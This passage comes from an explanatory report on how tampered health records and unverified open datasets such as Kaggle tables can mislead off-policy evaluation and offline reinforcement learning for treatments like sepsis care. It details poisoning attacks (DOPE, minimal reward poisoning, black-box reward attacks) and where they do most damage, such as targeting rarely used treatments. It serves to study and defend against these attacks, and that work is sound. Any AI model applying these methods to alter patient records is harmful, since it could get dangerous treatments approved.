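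Other derived copies are harder to trace. *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*, a study of methods for filling in missing values, used a version of MIMIC-III that another research team had already processed. This is a legitimate practice that saves a lot of work, but readers can't check the study's values against the official release without first repeating the earlier team's processing.

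The last copy is the analyst's own. An alteration there affects one study directly, but other people have almost no way to see it because they rely on the paper's description of the data, which can be badly wrong. Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, found three papers that reported testing lie-detection models on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from a public dataset that Wolsink had helped create. The dataset contains no EEG, yet all three papers were published before Wolsink noticed the error. A decision to retract came three days after a comment on the published work.

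Wolsink's case is not medical and does not involve an attack on the shared data. The error was also far easier to spot than a few false blood pressures would be, because an entire type of measurement was missing. MIMIC is so widely used that its makers could hardly read every paper that cites it with the same attention.

### Open uploads to Kaggle

Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share datasets and compete to build models, has none of these stages. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets and has 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. A user can upload a table of supposed patients, and Kaggle relies on its community to report the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from and who has changed it. Gong and colleagues' assumption that almost anyone can contribute to an open collection holds for Kaggle, though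 it fits MIMIC-IV poorly.

In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) traced the use of two popular Kaggle datasets in the medical literature. Both were tables of patient characteristics, one for stroke and the other for diabetes. The team assessed them on nine items about data and their origin from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. Both scored zero, according to a statement from Gibson's university, QUT (2026). The team found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and could not verify that either dataset was authentic.

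The values also looked wrong. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is suspicious because real hospital data have many gaps. MIMIC-IV was deliberately left untidy, so an invented record there would need plausible gaps and errors to blend in.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published prediction-model studies based on the two datasets. The Medical Republic reports that the studies came from research teams in 32 countries, and that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one, and 86 review articles cited the models. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on the team, said the reviews had a laundering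 effect because few of their readers check the original data.

There is little evidence of clinical use. Retraction Watch describes one article that announced use at a hospital in Indonesia, another that reported a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. These are the researchers' own statements, and they don't show how many patients the models affected or whether anyone was harmed. According to The Medical Republic, none of the 125 studies appeared in policy documents, though two stroke-risk calculators based on the data were still publicly accessible in mid-2026.

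Nobody has shown that an attacker made these datasets. They may be synthetic data uploaded for practice, which Kaggle told Retraction Watch are legitimate on its site but not meant as primary evidence for medical decisions. The models were also supervised, meaning they learned to predict a known outcome from labelled examples rather than learning treatment policies. The case does show that data nobody could verify passed peer review, entered literature reviews and apparently reached a few clinics. An attacker who uploaded a false dataset would have faced the same weak checks.

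Some of the researchers tried to say where the stroke data came from, but their accounts conflicted. Two papers mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, while others named the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or electronic records from the consulting firm McKinsey. When Gibson and Barnett publicly questioned one paper, its corresponding author responded by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted that paper in April 2026.

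By July 10, journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles based on the two datasets, or about 6%, according to QUT. The stroke table remained online, and researchers went on using it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a July preprint that justified using the dataset by noting that more than 100 articles had done so, a figure taken from the work that had called the data unreliable.

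Kaggle removed a different dataset, a collection of facial photographs that supposedly showed people who had had strokes. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke, and some showed celebrities, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but that did not get it removed. He then matched four of the pictures to an article in a Canadian dental journal and alerted the journal, which complained about copyright. By July, Kaggle had taken the collection down. *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper based on the collection on June 29, but at least two other papers published in 2026 also used it.

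The page for the photographs now shows an error with no explanation, and Kaggle did not answer Retraction Watch's question about how it tells users about removals. PhysioNet is better placed to do so because it publishes release notes and has a list of people to contact, since everyone with access to MIMIC-IV has signed an agreement. Established health databases may also check data before release. Alan Katz of the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy told the journal JMIR that his centre employs full-time staff to validate new data before uploading them.

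Open datasets also circulate in multiple copies. *Copycats* (2024) examined 30 popular datasets on community platforms, ten of them medical, and found duplicates, vague licences, missing descriptions and a lack of persistent identifiers. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* notes that some Kaggle datasets also have no fixed version identifier. Two studies that cite the same Kaggle page may therefore have used different files.

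Republishing a copied dataset can make it look more trustworthy. Elzeki (2026), in *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction*, merged three Kaggle datasets into one with 143,960 patient records and published it in another repository with its own permanent identifier. Nothing shows that the merged dataset includes the stroke table that Gibson and colleagues examined. Still, a researcher who finds the merged version has to trace the records back one more step to learn where they came from and whether they describe real patients.

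The extent of the problem is unclear. Studies in some fields often depend on a few open datasets. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that 60 of 169 studies used the same 400-case dataset or a direct copy of it. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, Kaggle was the most common source of data, at about 30% across 213 studies. Heavy use does not make a dataset false, but it means that any fault affects more studies. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the ones it came across were typical.

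## How can a few altered records mislead the evaluation of a treatment policy?

An attacker may get a bad treatment policy approved by altering the records that researchers use for off-policy evaluation, without changing the policy itself. The evaluation multiplies many ratios together or passes values back from step to step, so a small false entry can have a large effect on the estimate. Experiments have measured this effect using simulated patients, vehicles and grids. They show how the estimators behave, but not how far a real hospital's estimate would move.

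### Five ways to estimate a policy's value

Four of the five estimators in the main experiments use importance weights. Suppose clinicians give a patient like the 67-year-old woman a litre of fluid and a low dose of norepinephrine in 40% of similar cases, and the evaluation policy would do so in 80%. That step then counts double. Over several steps, the ratios multiply:

ρᵢ,ₜ = the product, over steps k = 0 to t, of π(aᵢ,ₖ | sᵢ,ₖ) / b(aᵢ,ₖ | sᵢ,ₖ)

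Here i is the patient, π the evaluation policy and b the behaviour policy. The importance weight ρ is the probability of the recorded actions under the evaluation policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. If the evaluation policy would never have given one of the recorded treatments, the weight drops to zero and the patient no longer counts from that step on.

Weighted importance sampling averages the patients' returns Gᵢ, using the weights of their whole trajectories:

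V = Σᵢ ρᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ ρᵢ

This is an average of returns that patients actually had, so it must fall between the lowest and highest of those returns.

Per-decision importance sampling gives each reward only the weight built up to that point, since later treatments cannot affect an earlier reward. It divides by the number of patients, N, instead of the total weight:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ ρᵢ,ₜ rᵢ,ₜ

If the behaviour policy is known exactly, this estimate is right on average, but a few large weights can push it far outside the range of possible results. Consistent per-decision importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the total weight at each step:

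V = Σₜ γᵗ (Σᵢ ρᵢ,ₜ rᵢ,ₜ / Σᵢ ρᵢ,ₜ)

This refinement helps little in the usual sepsis set-up, where the only reward comes at the end. If every stay has the same number of steps, the consistent version gives exactly the same estimate as weighted importance sampling.

Bellman residual minimisation uses no weights. It fits a function q(s, a), the expected return of giving treatment a in state s and following the evaluation policy afterwards. The value of a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the method looks for the q that comes closest to satisfying this in the recorded transitions:

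minimize Σ [q(s, a) − r − γq(s′, π(s′))]²

The policy's estimated value is the average of q over the patients' first states. Fitted Q-evaluation, which is more common in medicine, estimates the same function through repeated regressions.

The weighted doubly robust estimator, which Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, combines the two approaches. It starts from a fitted value function and corrects it with weighted records. Writing v(s) for the value of a state under the evaluation policy and wᵢ,ₜ for a patient's share of the total weight at step t,

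V = (1/N) Σᵢ v(sᵢ,₀) + Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ,ₜ [rᵢ,ₜ − q(sᵢ,ₜ, aᵢ,ₜ) + γv(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁)]

The term in square brackets is the gap between what the function predicted and what the record contains. If the function is accurate, the gaps average about zero and the weights have little effect. If the function is poor but the weights are right, the correction removes most of the function's error. Setting q and v to zero reduces the formula to consistent per-decision importance sampling.

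Weighting each trajectory by its share of the total weight makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards the clinicians' results. Thomas and Brunskill point out that with only one trajectory the share is always 1, so on average the estimator returns the value of the behaviour policy, whatever policy is being evaluated. The bias shrinks as the number of trajectories grows.

Researchers still rely on these methods. The OVISS study used weighted importance sampling, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) evaluates intensive-care policies with weighted, weighted per-decision and doubly robust estimators.

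### How one false record gains influence

Suppose three patients had one treatment decision each. The first survived, which counts as 1, and the other two died, which counts as 0. Their weights are 2, 1 and 1. Dividing the sum of the weighted outcomes by the number of patients gives 2/3, or 0.67. Dividing the same sum by the total weight gives 2/4, or 0.50.

The first patient's weight is 1/0.5, or 2, because the evaluation policy would certainly have given the recorded treatment and the estimated probability of clinicians giving it was 0.5. If tampering lowers that estimate to 0.05, the weight becomes 1/0.05, or 20. The unnormalised estimate then rises from 0.67 to 20/3, or 6.67, and the normalised one from 0.50 to 20/22, or 0.91, even though no patient's recorded treatment or outcome has changed.

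Normalisation limits the damage from altered records but also makes it harder to notice, because an analyst would immediately reject a survival rate of 667% but might well believe one of 91%.

An attacker can change the probability because researchers have to estimate the behaviour policy, usually from the same records. If the woman's blood pressure were recorded as 88 instead of 58, norepinephrine would look like an unusual choice, and a fitted model would give it a low probability. The false record would also slightly change the model's estimates for every other patient. Because the evaluation policy chooses treatments by state, the change could affect the top of the ratio as well as the bottom.

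Errors in the estimated behaviour policy can distort an evaluation even without tampering. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, simulated an agent that took 15 steps around a map, with five possible moves at each step. They found that an average error of 0.06 in the estimated action probabilities could change the policy's estimated value by more than 50%. Errors multiply over a trajectory, so if tampering made each of 18 estimated probabilities 10% too low, the final weight would be 6.7 times its correct value.

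In real sepsis records, estimates of clinicians' treatment habits are least accurate for the sickest patients, who are also the smallest group. Raghu and colleagues measured the distance between estimated and observed habits on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a neural network, the distance was 0.21 among the least ill patients and 0.43 among the most ill. For a simpler method, which looked up what clinicians did for the most similar patients, the distances were 0.13 and 0.20.

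Bellman residual minimisation avoids this weakness but has another. It calculates the value of each state from the value of the next, so an error in one state's value carries back to earlier states. If false records make a state at the last of 18 steps look 10 points better than it is, and the evaluation policy leads there, the estimated value at the first step rises by about 8.4 points at γ = 0.99. The fitted function also has far fewer coefficients than there are records, so a false record changes coefficients that are also used to estimate values for patients whose own records are correct.

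The weighted doubly robust estimator is vulnerable to both kinds of error. "Doubly robust" means it tolerates either a bad value function or bad weights, as long as the other component is good. But researchers often fit both components to the same records, so an attacker who alters those records may be able to corrupt both.

### The DOPE attack

The main study of such attacks is by Lobo and colleagues, who presented it at a conference on artificial intelligence in August 2022. Their framework is called DOPE, short for data poisoning attacks on off-policy evaluation. Finding the most damaging changes within the attacker's budget of α and ε is a problem with two levels:

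maximize v(θ(D + δ), D + δ) − v(θ(D), D) over the changes δ,

where θ(D) is the θ that minimizes L(θ, D).

θ stands for whatever the analyst fits to the data D, such as the behaviour policy or the value function, and L measures how badly it fits. The lower level is the analyst's ordinary work of fitting a model. The upper level is the attacker's search for changes that will make this work give the wrong answer.

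An exact search is impossible, because the analyst's model would have to be fitted again for every candidate set of changes. The cancer simulation in the study has 15,000 transitions, and there are more than 10¹²⁹⁰ ways to choose 5% of them. DOPE therefore uses influence scores, which measure how strongly the estimated value responds to a small change in one record. The score of record xᵢ has two parts:

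Iᵢ = ∂v/∂xᵢ + (∂v/∂θ)(∂θ/∂xᵢ)

The first part is the record's direct effect on the estimate, and the second is its effect through the fitted model. For small changes, the total shift in the estimate is roughly the sum of each record's score times its change. Under this approximation, the best attack alters the records with the largest scores and moves each one as far as ε allows in the direction that helps the attacker.

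In the three-patient example, the normalised estimate initially rises by 0.125 for each unit added to the first patient's weight. At that rate, the full increase of 18 would raise it by 2.25, but the true rise is 0.41. DOPE guards against such errors by trying smaller versions of its changes and checking that the estimate moves in the intended direction. Lobo and colleagues point out that the best possible attack must do at least as much damage as the one their shortcut finds.

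Influence scores can also help defenders. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020), Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues used them to pick out records for experts to review.

### What happened in five simulations

Lobo and colleagues tested the attack in two medical simulations, two standard control problems (Mountain Car and Cartpole) and a map-crossing task of their own, Gridworld. The table gives the size of each dataset and the direction they tried to move the estimate. Their appendix has two "Cancer" headings, and the settings under the second are inferred to be for Cartpole.

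| Domain | Task | Trajectories × steps | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | give chemotherapy or not | 500 × 30 | raise the estimate |
| HIV | choose among four treatments | 1,000 × 50 | lower it |
| Gridworld | move across a map | 500 × 50 | lower it |
| Mountain Car | drive a car up a hill | 250 × 150 | raise it |
| Cartpole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 1,000 × 100 | raise it |

In each domain, they trained a neural network to choose actions and used it as the evaluation policy. The behaviour policy was the same policy with random actions mixed in, 10% of the time for HIV and 5% in the other domains. They estimated the behaviour policy by logistic regression and raised any probability below 0.01 to 0.01. This caps the weight of a single step at 100, but two steps can still produce a weight of 10,000.

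The next table shows how much the attack changed each estimate, as a percentage of the estimate before tampering. The attack moved each altered record by up to half the typical distance between two states. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Domain | Bellman residual | Weighted | Per-decision | Consistent per-decision | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.85–0.97 | 0.69 | 9.0–10.7 | 0.48–0.58 | 3.4–3.7 |
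| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.09–0.24 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Mountain Car | 0.05–0.07 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Cartpole | 0 | 0.02–0.05 | 4.5–41 billion | 0 | 0 |

It is unclear how many records these attacks altered. The caption of the original results table gives α as 1.0, which would mean every record, but the paper's introduction attributes the errors of over 340% in HIV and 100% in Mountain Car to altering 3–5% of the observed states. An appendix table supports the lower figure for HIV, giving errors of 334% for Bellman residual minimisation and 118% for the weighted doubly robust estimator with α at 0.05, though with a slightly less random behaviour policy. For the other domains, the fraction behind the tabulated errors is uncertain. The paper also mentions significant errors from altering "0.05%" of the data, but that experiment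 changed α in steps of two percentage points, so the figure was probably meant to be 5%.

Weighted importance sampling was almost immune in HIV, where its estimate moved by at most 0.1%. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalisation reduces the importance of any single record, especially when rewards are spread evenly along the trajectory. Another possible reason is that the trajectories had similar returns. If one patient's weight changes slightly, the estimate changes in proportion to

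(Gᵢ − V) / Σᵢ ρᵢ

so a patient whose return is close to the average has almost no effect, whatever the weight. The behaviour policy in the simulation took the same actions as the evaluation policy most of the time, so many returns may have been close together. In the usual sepsis set-up they are not, because each patient scores either +15 or −15. The near-immunity may therefore not carry over to sepsis.

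In the HIV results, the doubly robust estimator did far worse than consistent per-decision importance sampling alone, which changed by less than 0.3%. This also fits the estimator's design, which combines that sampling method with a fitted value function of the kind that changed by more than 340%.

The ranking reversed in Mountain Car, where weighted importance sampling had an error of 100% and the two methods with value functions were barely affected. Trajectory length is likely one factor. If the random actions were drawn evenly from all those available, only one or two of the 250 trajectories would follow the evaluation policy for all 150 steps, compared with about 20 of the 1,000 in HIV. Runs that reach the hilltop early would raise the Mountain Car figure somewhat. With so few matching trajectories, the estimate depends heavily on each one.

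An error of exactly 100% is suspicious. In the standard version of Mountain Car, each step costs one point, so every return is negative. Raising a negative estimate by 100% would bring it to zero, but an average of negative returns can't be zero. The altered states may have made nearly all the weights so small that the computer treated their total as zero. That would be a real software failure, but an analyst who looked at the weights would notice it immediately, so it is weaker evidence that an attacker could produce a believable false estimate.

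Errors as large as those in the HIV experiments would also be easy to notice in sepsis. With 15% mortality and rewards of +15 for survival and −15 for death, the clinicians' average return is about 10.5 before discounting. A fall of 340% would take it to about −25, which is below the worst possible score of −15. The experiments found smaller errors with smaller budgets, so a careful attacker could presumably stop at a believable figure.

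Lobo and colleagues compared DOPE with three simpler methods to find out whether this damage requires a deliberate attack. One altered random records in random directions. Another, adapted from a well-known attack on image classifiers, was designed to make the analyst's model fit badly but did not target the value estimate. Neither caused significant error, which suggests that ordinary recording mistakes would do much less harm than deliberately chosen changes of the same size.

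The third method chose records at random but moved each one in the most damaging direction. In the cancer and HIV simulations, it did almost as much damage as the full attack, perhaps because all the records had similar influence scores. If that held for real patients, an attacker with access to only some records could do nearly as much damage as one who could pick the most influential. The attacker would still have to know which way to change each record, which the attack works out from the data and the analyst's methods.

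### Could standard anomaly detectors find the altered records?

In an appendix, Lobo and colleagues ran two general-purpose anomaly detectors on data in which DOPE had altered 5% of the records. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags records that it can separate from the rest in a few splits. Local Outlier Factor flags records in sparser regions than their neighbours. The true positive rate is the share of altered records that a detector flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered records that it flagged.

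| Estimator under attack | Domain | Isolation Forest: true / false positives | Local Outlier Factor: true / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted doubly robust | Cancer | 100% / 26% | 2% / 5% |
| Weighted doubly robust | HIV | 47% / 16% | 8% / 7% |
| Weighted doubly robust | Gridworld | 100% / 90% | 1% / 7% |
| Per-decision | Cancer | 100% / 31% | 0% / 5% |
| Per-decision | HIV | 17% / 17% | 32% / 7% |
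| Per-decision | Gridworld | 100% / 50% | 3% / 6% |

Isolation Forest caught every altered record in the cancer data, but it also flagged at least a quarter of the unaltered ones. As a result, in the doubly robust case, only 750 of the roughly 4,450 flagged transitions, or about one in six, had been altered. In the HIV data, it missed more than half of the altered records in one test and did no better than chance in the other. Local Outlier Factor raised fewer false alarms but missed most of the tampering. In the cancer and Gridworld data, it was more likely to flag an unaltered record than an altered one.

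Deleting every record that Isolation Forest flags would be a poor remedy in intensive care, because the most unusual records often belong to the sickest patients, and a treatment policy has to work for them too. A hospital could instead review the flagged records by hand, if it had time to check five unaltered records for each altered one.

The test covers only two detectors, neither of which uses knowledge of physiology, so it does not show that a check designed for patient data would fail. But keeping ε at half the typical distance between states was enough to get most of the tampering past one common detector. Qiu and colleagues reached a similar view in a study of attacks on policy learning and called for defences that go beyond simple outlier detection.

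### Would the results hold for real patients?

In the main result, an attack on data from simulated HIV patients lowered the policy's estimated value, which could lead evaluators to reject a good policy. Approving a bad treatment policy is the more frightening outcome, and it would require an attack that raises the estimate. The only medical test of such an attack used a cancer simulation, where the largest error was about 11% and the weighted importance sampling estimate changed by 0.69%. These results are weak evidence that tampering could get a harmful treatment approved.

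The attacks were tested on linear value functions. DOPE can in principle attack neural networks, but calculating the influence scores then takes a lot of computation, and it is not known whether networks would be easier or harder to mislead. The attacks also did not change recorded outcomes, so the results may understate how much an attacker could distort the evaluation by falsifying deaths and survivals.

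The simulations were also unusually favourable to the analyst, because the behaviour policy was almost a copy of the evaluation policy. Lobo and colleagues chose this to study cases that are hard to attack. When they raised the share of random actions in the HIV simulation from 5% to 25%, the error of the doubly robust estimator rose from 118% to 1,489%, and that of Bellman residual minimisation from 334% to 427%. Learned treatment policies can differ from clinicians' habits much more than this. The OVISS rule, for example, would have given vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients as clinicians did.

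In real sepsis data, such a difference can leave most patients with a weight of zero. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned a policy from MIMIC-III and evaluated it on 3,855 other patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, because the rest had received at least one treatment that the policy would not have chosen. The 25 were also atypical, with stays averaging 3.7 time steps compared with 13 in the whole dataset. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment could be evaluated on only 167 patients.

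If those 25 patients had equal weights, changing one recorded death to a survival would raise the estimated survival rate by 4 percentage points. In a plain average over all 3,855 patients, it would add less than 0.03 points. A limit on the share of records an attacker can alter does not account for this difference, because a handful of the right records could matter more than hundreds of others. The attacker would need to know which patients had those records, and that depends on the policy, the definition of the states and the random split of the data. Someone altering MIMIC years before a study would not know any of these.

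The same problem occurs on a larger scale in stroke data. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to evaluate policies for preventing blood clots. Although each trajectory had only two steps, the effective sample size for importance sampling was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee considers importance sampling unusable when this share is below 10% and relied on fitted Q-evaluation instead.

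Weighted and consistent per-decision importance sampling resisted DOPE best in the cancer, HIV and Gridworld simulations, but with real patient data their estimates may depend on a few dozen records. Fitted Q-evaluation uses all the records, but it belongs to the same family as Bellman residual minimisation, which did worst in the HIV test. Lobo and colleagues did not attack fitted Q-evaluation, so its vulnerability is unknown.

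Both approaches can also mislead when no one has tampered with the data. In one of the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to do better than all the others, because only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards its score, and they were already less ill. Using fitted Q-evaluation, Rhee found a significant benefit for a learned stroke policy (p = 0.0002). The benefit fell by three quarters and was no longer significant once the reward excluded the part of the outcome that patients' initial condition could predict. Because untampered data can produce errors like these, a surprising estimate is only weak evidence of tampering.

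### Are there estimators that resist corruption?

Little work since 2022 has tried to make off-policy evaluation withstand deliberate tampering. The closest theoretical result is in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025), which studies temporal-difference learning. This method estimates a policy's value by repeatedly adjusting each state's estimated value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Maity and Mitra consider an attacker who replaces each reward with a false one with probability α. They prove that the attacker can make the standard method converge to any estimate, however small α is.

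The proof works because the attacker can make false rewards as large as they like. If the true reward is 0 and the attacker controls 1% of the observations, a false reward of 100 in each raises the measured average to 1. In sepsis research, the reward is usually computed from the patient's outcome and cannot exceed 15 in either direction, so an attacker who altered 1% of outcomes could move the average by at most 0.3 points. The result is more worrying for rewards built from laboratory values, unless researchers limit those values too.

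Maity and Mitra also give a version that resists the attack. It uses a median of means, which divides the observations into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so a few extreme values can spoil only a few groups. The remaining error is roughly proportional to α, and they prove that no method can avoid an error of that order. But their attacker changes only rewards. Their data also come from the policy under evaluation, so the method uses no estimated behaviour policy or importance weights and does not address the weakness in the three-patient example.

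Work on treatments with a single decision comes closer to that weakness. *SHIFT* (2026) tested methods for estimating how a treatment's effect varies between patients when some recorded outcomes are extreme. With 10% of outcomes contaminated, the error of one doubly robust method rose from 3.3 to 45.7, because dividing by small treatment probabilities magnified the false values. The error of an alternative method that limits the influence of large errors stayed near 0.2. The data were simulated and the contamination did not come from an attacker who had studied the method, so a deliberate attack might do more damage. Nobody appears to have extended this approach to 18 treatment decisions in a row and tested it against DOPE.

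Other recent methods solve related problems. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) limit the effect of extreme values while a policy is being learned. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves estimated weights and reduces the average error in policy value from 2.99 to 0.71 on a set of benchmark tasks, but it corrects unintentional estimation errors rather than tampering. The word "robust" can be misleading here, because Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement learning*, use it to describe an estimator for MIMIC-III that varies less from sample to sample.

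Small effective samples would make any of these defences harder to use in sepsis. A median of means needs enough patients in each group for the group's average to be reliable. With all the statistical weight on 25 patients, ten groups would have two or three each, and one accurately recorded death could change a group's average as much as a false record would.

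## How can altered records change the policy that is learned?

An attacker can also target the policy itself by altering the records an algorithm learns it from. The simplest method is reward poisoning, which changes the rewards but not the states or treatments. In sepsis research, that mostly means changing which patients are recorded as having survived. Ma and colleagues showed in 2019 how to find the smallest such attack on a basic algorithm, and later studies attacked algorithms that researchers use today. These studies used simulated robots and cars and small artificial problems, so anything the results suggest about patient records is inference.

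### The cheapest set of false rewards

The algorithm that Ma and colleagues attacked works in two stages. From the records, it estimates how often each treatment leads from one state to another, and what reward each treatment earns on average in each state:

R(s, a) = (1/n(s, a)) Σ r

The sum runs over the n(s, a) transitions in which a patient in state s received treatment a. The algorithm then calculates the best policy as if these estimates were exact.

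The attacker wants it to arrive at a chosen policy π† instead, and looks for false rewards r′ that

minimize ‖r′ − r‖, subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m for every state s and every treatment a other than π†(s).

Here ‖r′ − r‖ is the total size of the changes, and m is a margin that rules out ties. Because the attacker does not change the states or treatments, the estimated transitions between states stay fixed, and all the conditions are linear in the rewards. Standard software can therefore find the smallest successful attack exactly, whereas DOPE has to approximate.

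The smallest test had two states, two actions (stay or move) and four records, with γ = 0.9. Staying earned 1 and moving earned 0, so the best policy was to always stay. The attacker wanted the algorithm to learn to always move, with a margin of 1. The smallest change to the rewards that achieves this is to swap them, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0.

Ma and colleagues prove that an attack of this kind exists for every target policy, assuming that the attacker can set rewards of any size and that the data include at least one example of every treatment in every state. Neither assumption usually holds for sepsis records, because survival or death fixes the reward and clinicians never give some treatments to patients in some states. The proof therefore does not show that an attacker could teach a sepsis algorithm any policy they chose.

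They also prove limits on the cost. If the cost is the sum of all the changes, then

½(1 − γ)Δ·n_min ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ)Δ·T

T is the number of transitions, and n_min is the number of records of the rarest combination of state and treatment. Δ is the largest gap in any state between the target treatment and a better alternative, plus the margin. These limits are too far apart to predict how much an attacker would have to change. With γ = 0.99, 360,000 transitions and 20 records of the rarest combination, the upper limit is about 3.6 million times the lower one. The limits still show that an attacker can promote a policy with little change if the records already make it look nearly as good as the best one, whether or not it really is.

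### A common dose and a rare one

Suppose clinicians gave dose A to 100 patients in the same state, of whom 80 survived, and dose B to 20 patients, of whom 12 survived. An algorithm that compares average survival chooses A, by 80% to 60%. If an attacker changes five of the eight deaths under B to survivals, B rises to 17 out of 20, or 85%, and the algorithm chooses B. Making A look worse instead would require changing 21 survivals to deaths, which lowers A to 59%. Each altered record moves B's average by 5 percentage points but A's by only 1, so an attacker can change the policy with fewer alterations by targeting rarely used treatments.

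Most modern offline algorithms, such as Conservative Q-Learning, are pessimistic, meaning they mark down treatments with little data or stay close to what the records contain. A simple version subtracts 1/√n from each dose's average, where n is the number of patients who received it. Dose A then scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and dose B scores 0.60 − 0.22 = 0.38. Five false survivals raise B's score only to 0.63, so the attacker now needs seven, which raise it to 0.73.

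An attacker could also delete patients or invent them. The table shows how many records each method would take.

| How the attacker makes B look better than A | Plain averages | With the 1/√n penalty |
|---|---|---|
| change deaths under B to survivals | 5 | 7 |
| delete deaths under B | 6 | 8 |
| invent survivors under B | 21 | 31 |
| change survivals under A to deaths | 21 | 33 |

The penalty raises the price of each attack by between 33% and 57%, but prevents none of them.

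Pessimism does protect the rarest treatments from attacks that only change recorded outcomes. If only 11 patients had received dose B, it would score less than 0.70 even if the records showed that all 11 had survived. To promote dose B, the attacker would also have to invent patients or make A look worse. With pessimism, the easiest treatments to promote are therefore uncommon ones that still have a dozen or more patients.

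Groups as small as 20 transitions are normal in this kind of research. The benchmark by Choudhary and colleagues has 716 states and 25 treatments, which make 17,900 combinations. A cohort of 20,000 stays therefore has at most about 20 transitions per combination on average, and many combinations would have fewer because clinicians use some treatments far more than others.

### Changing rewards without knowing the algorithm

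In their black-box attack, Xu and colleagues assume that the victim's algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it looks for the best policy among those the records cover well. The attack therefore identifies good and bad policies within that range, then lowers the rewards for actions typical of the good ones and raises them for actions typical of the bad ones.

The experiments used simulated robots that hop, walk or run, with six pairings of a dataset and an algorithm. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. Two other tests served as comparisons. One inverted a random 30% of the rewards, which used the same budget, and the other inverted every reward.

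| Robot and source of its data | Algorithm | Unaltered | Designed attack | Random 30% inverted | All inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert policies | TD3+BC | 91 | 76 | 90 | 13 |
| Hopper, medium and expert policies | TD3+BC | 106 | 82 | 100 | 17 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | IQL | 44 | 38 | 44 | 1 |
| Walker2D, one medium policy | CQL | 82 | 73 | 77 | 68 |
| Walker2D, training history | IQL | 80 | 32 | 79 | 0 |
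| Hopper, training history | CQL | 85 | 30 | 25 | 1 |

CQL stands for Conservative Q-Learning. TD3+BC adds imitation of the recorded actions to TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. IQL, or Implicit Q-Learning, avoids estimating the value of actions not in the data.

The designed attack lowered the total score by 32%, from 488 to 331. Random inversion lowered it to 414, but most of that loss came from the last Hopper test, where random inversion did slightly more damage than the designed attack. Across the other five tests, random inversion lowered the total by less than 4%, while the designed attack lowered it by 25%. The designed attack was not always the strongest, since an older attack adapted from online learning reduced the HalfCheetah training-history score to 2.

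Xu and colleagues also lowered the cap on each change from twice the largest reward to the largest reward itself. The attack became slightly more effective because the same total budget then covered more records. Checking only for extreme rewards would probably not have stopped it.

When every reward was inverted, most policies became useless, but the Walker2D policy trained on data from a single medium-quality policy still scored 68, down from 82. Those data contained little very bad behaviour, so a cautious algorithm had little of it to learn. Hospital records may offer similar protection against absurd policies, because clinicians rarely try treatments they know to be harmful. The records would offer less protection against choosing the wrong dose from several that clinicians routinely use.

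### Where altered states and treatments do most damage

Zhou and colleagues altered states and actions but not rewards. They looked for short sequences of decisions that were rare in the data and changed them slightly to resemble common ones. This left the algorithm with few examples of what to do in unusual situations.

Their argument for attacking sequences rests on the ratio between how often the new policy would take an action and how often the data contain it. These ratios multiply across steps, as importance weights do. If the ratio is 2 at each step, the product reaches 32 over five steps and about 262,000 over the 18 steps of a sepsis trajectory. The upper limit on the error in the policy's estimated value grows with this product, though the actual error may be far smaller.

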